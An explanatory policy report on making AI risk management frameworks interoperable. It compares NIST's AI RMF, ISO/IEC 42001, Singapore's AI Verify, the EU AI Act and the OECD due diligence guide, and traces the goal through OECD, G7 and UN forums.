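# Interoperability of AI Risk Management Frameworks as an International Policy Goal

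## What does it mean for two AI risk frameworks to be interoperable?

An AI risk management framework is a set of steps or requirements for finding, assessing, reducing and overseeing the risks of AI systems. Governments, standards bodies and international organisations have published many of them, some voluntary and some legally binding. Two frameworks are interoperable to the degree that work done under one, such as a risk assessment, a test report or a certificate, can also be used under the other. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, supports interoperability on the grounds that national approaches range from light-touch guidance to binding regimes, and without coordination they may form a patchwork of incompatible rules that raises compliance costs and weakens governance.

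"Interoperability" has no fixed legal meaning when applied to AI risk frameworks. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI, compared eight frameworks and remarked that the word is "not a term of art". It found that several of the frameworks name interoperability as a goal, but that there is no agreement on how to put it into practice. An announcement that two frameworks are interoperable may therefore mean that officials have compared glossaries or that a regulator will accept a foreign certificate, a difference that matters greatly to a company deciding what to test and what to file.

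### Four kinds of framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A risk management framework sets out routine steps for dealing with risk. For example, a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs might rank women below equally qualified men. Under most frameworks, the developer would identify that possibility, estimate how often it happens and how much harm it does, test for it, change the program or add human review, monitor the program after release, and record who was responsible for each step. Frameworks differ in how much of this they spell out, whether anyone checks, and what happens after a failure.

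The best-known voluntary guidance is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which applies to any sector and any use. It has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and the people it may affect, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the response to the risks found. Each function divides into categories and subcategories. Measure 2.11, for instance, calls for an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but does not specify how much bias is acceptable. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may select among the categories, so two companies can both follow the framework but do quite different things.

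ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO, it sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against it, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for those auditors. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not establish how well any particular product performs.

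AI Verify, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and data protection commission announced in 2022, assesses individual AI systems. It combines technical tests with checks on the developer's processes, under 11 principles that include fairness, robustness and human oversight. According to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, a company may run the tests itself or bring in a third party, and AI Verify gives no pass or fail mark. The early version suited conventional predictive models and did not cover generative AI, but the testing framework covered both by the time of a comparison from NIST (2025).

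The EU's AI Act is binding law. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to establish, document and maintain a risk management system that runs continuously throughout the AI system's life. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date they begin to apply to this class of system.

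### Aligned rules and aligned institutions

In computing, interoperability usually means that two pieces of software can exchange data or work together. Howell and Ifayemi call this technical interoperability and distinguish it from policy and institutional interoperability. Policy interoperability concerns how similar the frameworks' provisions are and whether complying with one framework makes it easier to comply with another. Institutional interoperability concerns whether the bodies that apply the frameworks have similar enough functions to cooperate or recognise each other's work.

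Shared requirements and mutual acceptance of testing can exist separately. Two countries may write the same testing requirement into law but each insist that its own laboratories do the testing. They may also keep different requirements but trust each other's laboratories to test against them.

Howell and Ifayemi place policy interoperability on a spectrum from identical requirements to contradictory ones that nobody can obey at once. They expect most real difficulties to fall in between, where a company can comply with both frameworks but must run two sets of evaluations or write two sets of documents. The spectrum is a good measure of how similar frameworks are, but it is less useful for predicting how much duplicate work companies will avoid, because that also depends on whether someone with authority has agreed to accept the work already done.

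### Five degrees of connection

Sorting the arrangements by what a company may leave undone gives five degrees.

| Degree | Who decides | Legal effect | What a company may skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | International bodies or agencies that settle common terms | None | Some work of translating between terms |
| Mapping | Whoever draws up the table: an agency, a standards committee, a firm | None | Some searching and redrafting, where provisions match |
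| Equivalence | One authority, for its own territory | Meeting the foreign rules satisfies the domestic ones the decision covers | Separate compliance with those domestic rules |
| Mutual recognition | Two or more governments, by agreement | Each side accepts the other's rules, or the other's tests and certificates | Either the second set of rules or the second assessment |
| Harmonisation | Several jurisdictions that adopt the same rules or standards | Whatever force each jurisdiction gives the common text | Designing and documenting to different requirements |

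Shared vocabulary matters because two frameworks can define the same term differently. In NIST's framework, the consequences of a risk can be positive or negative, while the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A company's list of risks under one may therefore not be a list of risks under the other. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* offers common terms at the broadest level. Its four steps (define, assess, treat, govern) draw on NIST's framework, an older ISO standard on risk and the OECD's own guidance on responsible business. Learning these terms helps a company understand an unfamiliar framework, but does not meet any of that framework's requirements.

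A mapping, or crosswalk, links individual provisions of two frameworks. One that NIST hosts pairs subcategory Govern 1.5, on periodic review of the risk management process, with the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A company with records under those clauses can use the mapping to find material to reuse, but it still has to check whether that material is enough. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists mappings by government bodies, Microsoft and a software trade association, warns that a listing does not imply endorsement or mean that either document comprehensively covers the other. Mappings also go out of date. NIST is revising its framework after a 2025 White House plan told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so any mapping to version 1.0 may need revision too.

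The most important distinction is between mapping and equivalence. A mapping describes how two texts relate, and anyone competent can write one, whereas equivalence is a decision by an authority with power over the rules. That decision can be one-sided. For example, country A may accept compliance with country B's rules without B doing the same for A's.

A recent European case shows the legal effect such a decision can have, though it involves no foreign regime. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the AI Act. The standard covers quality management, which is the subject of the Act's Article 17, as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) notes. Companies could follow it from that month. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a "harmonised standard" only on 14 October,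 after the Commission published a decision in the EU's Official Journal. That status brings a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start from the assumption that a provider following the standard meets the corresponding part of the Act. A company doing the same work under the standard in September and November would have this presumption only in November.

Mutual recognition can apply to rules or to tests and certificates, and official language often blurs the distinction. Governments that recognise each other's *rules* allow a product that is lawful in one country to be sold in the other, even where the requirements differ. Governments that recognise each other's *tests and certificates* keep their own requirements but let a competent body in the other country check whether a product meets them. Recognising tests requires less trust, because a government relies on the other country's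 laboratories and auditors but not on its judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Common requirements for auditors, such as ISO/IEC 42006, can support this kind of recognition. Howell and Ifayemi discuss mutual recognition only for evaluations by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and treat it as a possibility for a later stage.

Harmonisation comes last in the table because it removes the differences between the requirements themselves, but it does not include everything listed above it. For example, Singapore has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, as the Singapore Standards eShop's *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) entry for the companion auditing standard indicates. Europe has adopted it too, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition. A company can therefore build one management system to the same international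 text in both places. But according to the European Parliament briefing, the AI Act so far has only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Following ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives the company no presumption of conformity with the Act, even though Europe has adopted the standard. A common text may also be undemanding, and Howell and Ifayemi warn against interoperability efforts that settle on a lowest common denominator.

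### One hiring tool in four markets

Suppose a firm in Singapore sells the CV-screening program described above in Singapore, the United States, Japan and the EU. In Singapore, it has completed AI Verify's process checks and a fairness test. Its American customers ask for evidence organised by NIST's framework, and its Japanese customers ask about Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. Once the high-risk rules apply, the EU will require a risk management system under Article 9, a quality management system under Article 17, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which the provider of a hiring tool carries out itself. The firm will also need an authorised representative in the Union, a role listed in the Act's scope provisions as reproduced by ETO, a research group that collects AI laws. Employment, discrimination and privacy laws apply in all four markets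 regardless of the AI frameworks, so this example leaves them aside.

With a **shared vocabulary**, the firm can write one glossary and arrange its four files in the same order. It must still prepare the content of all four, run whatever tests each customer or authority wants, and complete the whole EU procedure.

A **mapping** lets the firm reuse parts of its files. The Singapore-US mapping links AI Verify's fairness checks to parts of NIST's framework, and FPF notes that AI Verify can compute fairness metrics of the kind NIST suggests under Measure 2.11, so the firm can use material from its Singaporean file in its American one. The test itself may be less reusable, because NIST also wants performance demonstrated in conditions similar to those in which the system will operate, and American applicants differ from Singaporean ones. For Japan, the firm could work through NIST, which has a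 separate mapping with Japan's AI Safety Institute, but it would need to check the Japanese text directly because each inexact mapping loses some precision. In the EU, it must still produce every required document and complete the conformity assessment, though it may copy useful passages into the documents.

If the EU made an **equivalence** decision accepting AI Verify as satisfying Article 9, the firm could drop its separate Article 9 file and any testing that served only that article. It would still need the quality management system, the technical documentation, the representative and the conformity assessment for everything outside the decision. Nothing would change in the United States or Japan, where the frameworks in the example are voluntary and customers decide what evidence to accept. The decision would also be difficult to draft because AI Verify has no pass mark. Completing it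 shows that a firm has measured bias, not that the bias is low enough, so the EU would first have to define what result counts as meeting the framework.

Under **mutual recognition**, Singapore and the EU could accept either each other's tests and certificates or each other's rules. In the first case, a designated body in Singapore could test the program against EU requirements, and the firm would not have to repeat that test in Europe. The firm would still have to write the Article 9 and Article 17 documents and complete the EU conformity procedure, because EU rules would still govern the product. The saving would be modest for a hiring tool, since the Act already lets the provider assess its own conformity, but larger for products that need an outside assessor. In the second case, the firm could sell in the EU by complying with the rules at home, with no separate European file, test or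 approval for the matters the agreement covered. This would be a large concession by the EU because AI Verify is voluntary, so a program that nobody had been obliged to assess could enter a market where assessment is compulsory. Neither agreement would reduce the firm's work for Japan or the United States unless those countries joined.

Under full **harmonisation**, all four jurisdictions would adopt the same requirements, including the same limits on bias, so the firm could use one set of core documents and one test method everywhere. The firm might still need separate approval in each jurisdiction that required it, unless the authorities also agreed to recognise each other's assessments. It would also have reason to repeat some tests, because Japanese and German CVs differ in language and layout, as do the applicants themselves, and a program that ranks men and women evenly on one set of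 CVs may not do so on another.

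## How did interoperability become an international goal for AI?

Governments first endorsed interoperability for AI in 2019, when they had engineering standards in mind. They later applied the word to laws and risk management frameworks. The commitments have since spread from the OECD to the G7 and the United Nations, and most concern shared terms, voluntary codes and further meetings.

### From engineering standards to governance frameworks

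The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019. *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* (2025) calls its principles the first intergovernmental standards on AI. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, governments should promote global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI. This goal concerns the design of AI systems, not the laws that apply to them.

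In 2019 there were few such laws to connect, but by December 2022 the EU was negotiating its AI Act and NIST was about to publish its AI risk management framework. That month the EU-US Trade and Technology Council published a Joint Roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. The two sides planned to agree on common terms, cooperate in international standards bodies, and track AI risks together. They issued a list of 65 terms in May 2023 and a second edition in 2024, but the list did not change either side's rules.

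The digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, extended the goal to governance in April 2023. Meeting in Takasaki, Japan, they stressed the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks and acknowledged that members' approaches and policy instruments might differ. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process the following month, and by October it had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A questionnaire on how developers apply the code followed in February 2025. Japan's delegate told a UN meeting in July 2026 that about 70 countries and regions had endorsed the process through a "Friends Group".

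OECD members added the newer meaning of interoperability to their Recommendation in May 2024. The revised text commits governments to cooperate across jurisdictions to promote interoperable governance and policy environments, as appropriate. Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, said the organisation wants legal frameworks compatible enough for AI systems to operate across borders. It does not seek full harmonisation, he said, because its members differ in history, economic priorities and use of AI, much as they do on taxation or education.

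### The goal reaches the United Nations

According to Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance*, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had meanwhile proposed that an institution in a universal setting, such as the UN, reinforce the interoperability of governance efforts between jurisdictions, with human rights as a foundation. UN member states took up interoperability in the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement they adopted in September 2024.

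The Compact also promised a regular meeting on AI. The General Assembly created it when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Paragraph 4(d) of the resolution lists "the interoperability and compatibility of artificial intelligence governance approaches" as one of seven subjects for discussion. Listing a subject for discussion is a weak commitment, and a United Nations draft note on the meeting's structure weakened it further by promising to promote interoperability "where feasible".

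Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine-made transcript of the session on safety and interoperability, records broad agreement that interoperability does not require a single set of rules. The facilitator, from the UN's intellectual property agency, compared AI governance to electrical plugs, where countries keep different sockets and voltages and travellers use adapters. The facilitator considered harmonisation neither realistic nor entirely necessary. Brazil, Ethiopia and Australia made similar points.

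Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister and a co-chair of the session, made the most detailed proposal, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, countries would work on five things:

- shared terminology
- comparable risk classifications
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that other countries can use
- methods for evaluating AI in many languages

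They would also build "pathways" towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification, but she gave no date for achieving that recognition. The order makes sense, since it is hard for one country to accept an auditor's report from another if the two classify risks differently. It also means that the steps that would save companies the most work come last.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, suggested linking national regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before wide release. Finlay (2026) and co-author Bogantes Zamora took up the idea in September in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*. The two co-chairs wanted a small group of countries to run cross-border pilots and publish what they learned, as financial regulators already do through the Global Financial Innovation Network.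 They also asked the UN for a common reference baseline on safety, built from existing documents such as the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the ISO and NIST standards.

Some speakers in Geneva wanted to go beyond connecting different frameworks and harmonise at least a minimum set of rules. Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the authority that supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, said that civil aviation follows the same safety rules in Kabul and New York, and asked for basic safety and ethical rules for AI that would also apply everywhere. Bangladesh called for binding legal obligations and continued dialogue to harmonise approaches. These requests are in some tension with the facilitator's opening remarks.

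The official outcome, the Co-Chairs' Summary, settled none of this. Written by the representatives of El Salvador and Estonia who led the whole Dialogue, it identifies four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page sets out. The last states that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so cooperation is needed "to advance inclusive and interoperable approaches" and to make existing initiatives more coherent. The passage neither defines interoperability nor mentions Costa Rica's five items. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* had already used "inclusive and interoperable approaches" in the title of a session for government statements, so the phrase is weak evidence that delegates reached an agreement in Geneva.

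In its submission to the Dialogue, the OECD (2026) said that success would include a shared understanding of basic concepts and no duplication of existing work. It offered its own definition of an AI system, description of the AI lifecycle, scheme for classifying systems and common format for reporting incidents. On this view, the Dialogue would take existing frameworks to a wider audience. The OECD did not propose that governments accept compliance with each other's rules as compliance with their own.

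Countries outside the OECD might reasonably ask why they should use a common vocabulary they did not write. Pakistan's delegate in Geneva expressed the more general worry that if developing countries are absent when others make the norms, the standards are exported rather than shared.

### The G7 and China in 2026

The G7's language had shifted by the time its leaders met at Évian, France, in June 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, even though an updated version of its reporting questionnaire had come out in May. Interoperability appeared instead in the commitments on child safety, where the leaders undertook to move away from isolated national regulations towards a harmonised, interoperable framework among advanced economies.

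That goes further than the 2023 statement, in which ministers accepted that policy instruments would differ. But it covers a much narrower subject, and governments already largely agree about the harm. The G7 has not applied the same language to AI risk management in general.

China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, days after the Geneva Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which policy experts noted that the signatories were predominantly large emerging economies and included no Western countries, few African ones and few high-level representatives. The experts saw the launch as meant for appearances and lacking clear commitments. Chinese officials present WAICO, tentatively headquartered in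 Shanghai, as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation.

*Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (Fu, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news site China Economic Net, lists sustainable development among WAICO's core objectives. This means green power for AI, less water for cooling data centres and better management of old hardware. When WAICO was launched, China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

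These aims concern access to AI and the skills to use it far more than connecting different countries' rules. The Shanghai conference did produce initiatives on interoperability among AI agents, but these concern technical interoperability. Fu nevertheless says the practical hurdles are getting other countries to recognise certificates, other platforms to read watermarks and foreign regulators to trust test reports. Costa Rica's minister had described much the same goal in Geneva two weeks earlier.

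### Why governments want it

Governments and international bodies most often cite cost as the reason for seeking interoperability. According to the OECD's submission, differences in definitions, risk classes and reporting requirements make compliance more expensive and slow the spread of useful AI, particularly among small firms and public bodies. Gill said that researchers and developers from low-income countries also struggle with several regimes at once. Neither gave a figure for the cost. In Geneva, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, a technology company that operates in many countries, confirmed the burden but doubted that a shared taxonomy would relieve it. He said companies need mappings that go down to individual controls.

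A related argument concerns trade. Sheehan noted that only 8% of firms in the OECD area used AI in 2023 and argued that wider use would require less uncertainty and inconsistency between countries' rules. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates explained that an exporter may find the same model classed as high-risk in one country, lightly regulated in another and subject to a filing with the state in a third.

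Governments also hope to enforce their rules more effectively. Gill warned of regulatory arbitrage, in which developers move their work to places with weaker oversight. He also described accountability gaps, which arise because a system may pass through companies in several countries before it harms someone, making it difficult to establish whose law applies. The Emirati adviser gave the example of safety failures. Regulators have no legal duty to share incident reports across borders, so a failure in one country can recur in another before anyone there learns of it.

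The last reason is sovereignty. Much of interoperability's appeal to Brazil and Pakistan is that they could keep their own rules. Brazil's delegate said that compatibility should not restrict a state's right to adopt its own regulatory regime. Pakistan supported interoperability as a bridge between systems, but opposed any version in which "the rules of a few become binding on the many".

These reasons support different policies. A shared glossary doesn't limit sovereignty, but it also doesn't stop a developer from moving to a country with lax rules. To prevent that, the lax country would have to tighten its rules or other countries would have to restrict its products. Mutual recognition of rules would cut companies' costs, but governments would give up some control over their own markets. A government that cares most about regulatory arbitrage therefore has reason to seek common minimum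 rules, while one that cares most about autonomy has reason to stop at shared vocabulary and mapping between frameworks.

The declarations do not say how far interoperability should go, so states can sign them without changing their laws. This helps to explain why states with very different regimes supported the goal. The EU has a binding AI Act. China has required visible and machine-readable labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. China, the United States and the EU's member states all belong to the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus.

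States agreed less on what the rules should protect. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compared the written statements from Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. Leaving these terms out of a short statement does not amount to opposing them, and Japan has endorsed human rights language elsewhere, including in the OECD principles. Still, states can endorse interoperability without resolving this difference.

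The same openness limits what the goal can achieve. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the UN can convene governments but lacks the legal authority to turn their discussions into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines, which are things no developer or government may do. Many governments that now support interoperability would have to amend their laws to adopt such common rules.

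### What each forum means, and what it has promised

The term "interoperability" can cover nearly any form of cooperation. A policy network at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN-convened meeting, defines it to include the ways AI governance initiatives around the world could work together to have more impact. The intergovernmental commitments are somewhat narrower, but they differ in what they would connect.

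| Commitment | What it would connect | Product or date |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | AI systems, through technical standards | None for interoperability |
| EU-US Joint Roadmap, 2022 | Terms, standards work and risk monitoring | Shared list of terms, published in 2023 |
| G7 digital ministers, 2023 | Governance frameworks and tools for trustworthy AI | An action plan |
| G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 | Developers' practices, through a voluntary code | Code in October 2023, questionnaire in February 2025 |
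| OECD Recommendation, 2024 revision | Governance and policy environments | None for interoperability |
| UN resolution 79/325, 2025 | Governance approaches | Meetings in July 2026 and May 2027 |
| G7 leaders, 2026 | Child safety rules among advanced economies | No date in the account by Tanner and colleagues |

WAICO is missing from the table because its reported aims do not include connecting regulatory regimes. The products in the right-hand column exist, and developers can already use the term list or fill in the questionnaire. None of the products is an equivalence decision, and no forum has set a date for one.

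Costa Rica's five items come closest to a timetable, but they are one government's proposal. Their deadline is the second Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, led by the representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third Dialogue, as participants pointed out in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

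## What did the OECD find when it compared AI risk frameworks?

Between 2023 and 2026, the OECD compared the leading AI risk frameworks and found that they take companies through much the same steps but differ on what counts as a risk and whose conduct a company must examine. Its longest publication, a guide for companies published in February 2026, links those steps to provisions in 20 other frameworks, but the OECD warns that the links do not imply equivalence.

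### Four steps in common

The four steps (define, assess, treat, govern) come from *Advancing accountability in AI*, which the OECD (2023) published in February, a few weeks after NIST released its framework. A company defines which system it is examining, who is involved, and the criteria for judging risk. It assesses risks by looking for possible problems and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. It treats them by stopping, preventing or reducing the harm. It governs the whole process by keeping records, consulting the people concerned, reviewing results and making risk management part of how its staff work. The company repeats these steps at each phase of the system's life and uses the results of each step to inform the others.

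The OECD wants assessments to cover individual, aggregate and societal levels, because small risks can add up to a larger one. A CV-screening program might disadvantage women so slightly that no employer would notice it in one round of hiring. If several hundred employers use the program, many women could miss out on a job because of it.

In November 2023, the OECD published *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, which compared existing frameworks against the four steps to see where they matched. The OECD planned to include frameworks from ISO, NIST, the EU and its standards bodies, the engineering association IEEE, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), UNESCO and the OECD itself. The paper concluded that all the frameworks it analysed follow "a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent risk management process", although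 some elements differ.

The steps often go by different names. The glossary that the OECD later published, together with the tables in its 2026 guide, gives these counterparts:

| OECD's four steps | OECD due diligence | NIST | ISO 31000, a general risk standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Identify | Map | Scope, context, criteria |
| Assess | Assess | Measure | Risk assessment |
| Treat | Cease, prevent, mitigate and remedy | Manage | Risk treatment |
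| Govern (the part on reviewing results) | Track | Part of internal governance | Monitor and review |

Some of this agreement exists because the OECD drew its four steps partly from NIST's framework, ISO 31000 and its own due diligence guidance. A match with a framework the OECD had not drawn on would be better evidence that regulators had reached the same approach independently.

"Functionally equivalent" also describes the process a company follows, not the result it has to achieve. Two frameworks may both call for a bias assessment, but an internal memo could satisfy one while the other requires an independent test with a pass mark. The comparison predates the final EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, and Korea's later AI Basic Act. Yet the reference list of the 2026 guide shows that the OECD still relies on *Common guideposts* for its statement that due diligence is broadly aligned with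 other AI risk frameworks.

### What became of the work plan

*Common guideposts* was the first product of a five-step plan by an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. The group wanted frameworks to be interoperable, ideally before governments and companies put them into practice. The OECD warned that if incompatible frameworks proliferated, trustworthy AI could become more complex and costly to implement, and therefore less effective and harder to enforce.

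| What the group planned | What followed |
|---|---|
| Match existing frameworks to the four steps | *Common guideposts*, November 2023 |
| Compare concepts and terms, look for gaps and propose common terms | A draft paper on actors, issues and terminology, then the glossary in the 2026 guide |
| Turn the analysis into good practice on due diligence | The 2026 guide |
| Study how far certification schemes agree with OECD standards | The 2026 guide cites ISO/IEC 42001 but does not evaluate certificates |
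| Build an interactive online tool for comparing frameworks | Due in mid-2026, with no sign of it on the OECD's AI site menu in December |

The work on certification could have been especially useful to companies because they can show a certificate to customers or regulators, whereas a glossary helps them write their documents. If the OECD had found its due diligence steps fully covered by a scheme, authorities would have had a reason to consider accepting the scheme's certificate, though no obligation to do so.

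The online tool also matters because printed comparisons go out of date. In February 2026 the OECD said that a navigation tool, with updates on new frameworks and use cases, would appear later that year. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), published by AusNCP, Australia's contact point for the OECD's business guidelines, gave a firmer date. Companies would be able to compare national frameworks with the guide from the week of 29 June to 3 July, the 50th anniversary of the business guidelines.

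In December, the site menu on the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* listed an incident monitor, a policy toolkit and a catalogue of tools and metrics, but no tool for comparing frameworks. The OECD may host the tool elsewhere, so this is weak evidence that it missed the date. The site's *AI Risk & Accountability* page is out of date and still describes the company guide as something the expert group is developing.

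### The due diligence guide

The OECD released the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* at the AI Impact Summit in India. The OECD says all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back it. The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm from its own activities and its business relationships, not the checks investors make before buying a company. The idea comes from the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, voluntary principles that governments have committed to promote.

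The OECD addresses the guide to companies that supply inputs such as data, computing power or finance, to those that design, build or operate AI systems, and to those in any sector that use them. It expects less elaborate work from small firms. The process has six steps:

1. Write responsible conduct into company policies, and give senior managers and the board responsibility for it.
2. Identify and assess harm that has happened or could happen.
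3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has found and done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, when the company has caused or contributed to harm.

The OECD gives practical examples for each step. Under Step 3, a developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale might train a smaller one first. It might also release a model gradually, limit how many outputs a user can generate, or collect information about its customers. Remedies under Step 6 include compensation, medical care, an apology, and terminating the system.

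Companies may deal with the most significant risks first. Significance depends on likelihood and severity, and severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The OECD's example of a grave impact is a system that helps decide the length of prison sentences. Its examples of wide impact include data centres that use too much water in places where supplies are at risk.

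The OECD's expectations of a company also depend on how the company is connected to the harm. Under the guide, a company that causes harm should stop and repair it. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution, help to repair the damage and press the others responsible to act. A company that is directly linked to harm through a supplier or customer, without contributing to it, should use its influence over that business partner, but it has no duty to repair the harm.

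The OECD illustrates what it means to contribute to harm with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. The software flags behaviour such as frequent negative statements about the employer. One buyer, which had reportedly paid fines for unlawful union-busting, uses it to decide whom to dismiss for organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because it designed a product likely to have this effect, left out adequate safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record. In a variation, an academic institution obtains the software for a study but also monitors its own employees without their consent. In this case the seller has not contributed to the harm, because it had no warning from the stated use or the customer's record.

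In a third case, a company developing a skin cancer detector buys training images from a supplier whose workers label graphic pictures without psychological support. Many of the workers report damage to their mental health. The developer is directly linked to that harm, and if it keeps buying the images and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm.

None of this creates legal liability, but the guidelines behind it have a complaints procedure. Each participating country has a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines, and any individual or organisation can bring it a case against a company that operates or is based in that country. The office offers conciliation or mediation, must issue a final statement and can make recommendations. A job applicant who believed a CV-screening program had treated women unfairly could complain about its developer, even in a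 country without an AI law.

### Step 2 across five frameworks

The OECD begins each step with a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The table for Step 2, on identifying and assessing harm, has 18 rows, five of which are shown below.

| Framework | Type | Related provisions, according to the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Article 9(2), on identifying, analysing and evaluating known and foreseeable risks; Article 55(1), on general-purpose models with systemic risk |
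| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary guidance | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1 to 5 |
| AI Verify | Voluntary testing framework | Safety checks 4.1.1 to 4.3.1 |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding law | Articles 32, 33 and 35 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard open to certification | Clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2 and 8.4; Annex A.5, on assessing the impacts of AI systems |

The table is useful to a company that already has documentation under one of these frameworks. For example, if the Singaporean firm with the CV-screening program has a management system under ISO/IEC 42001, the table points it to five clauses and one part of an annex. The firm can then use its risk and impact assessments from those sections as the start of its Step 2 work. The table also shows which article of the AI Act covers similar topics.

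The entries vary in precision, however. The ISO/IEC 42001 entry cites individual clauses, while the NIST entry cites the whole Map function. Korea's entry lists three article numbers without describing them. The EU entry combines duties that fall on different companies. Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Singaporean firm would need only Article 9. Most of these entries don't specify the individual controls that Syed Ahmed of Infosys asked for in Geneva.

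A more serious problem for this firm, whose main risk is bias, is that the OECD's tables omit NIST's subcategory on fairness and bias. The OECD's glossary names Measure as NIST's counterpart to assessment, but the Step 2 table leaves Measure out. Measure 1 and 4 appear under Step 4, on tracking. Measure 2, which contains the fairness and bias subcategory (2.11), and Measure 3 appear in none of the six tables.

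AI Verify presents a similar problem. It covers fairness, but under Step 2 the OECD cites only its safety checks. In the Step 1 table, the OECD cites nearly all of AI Verify as one long range of numbers, which doesn't help the firm find the fairness test. The Step 2 table does cite a section on bias audits in British guidance, so the OECD did not set out to exclude bias. But a firm that relied only on the NIST and AI Verify rows could still overlook the provisions it needed most.

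The table also doesn't show which part of Step 2 each provision supports. In that step, a company scans broadly for risks, studies the worst ones in depth, works out whether it caused, contributed to or is merely linked to each harm, and decides what to address first. The frameworks in the table are most likely to help with the scan and the in-depth study. The question of involvement comes from the OECD's own business guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, so a company would probably have to answer it from scratch.

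### "Not an equivalency framework"

These tables show where a company can find similar requirements or expectations, but the OECD says each one is "not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the expectations may vary. It also says companies should not rely on the guide as a "blueprint for compliance" with laws that draw on OECD due diligence standards.

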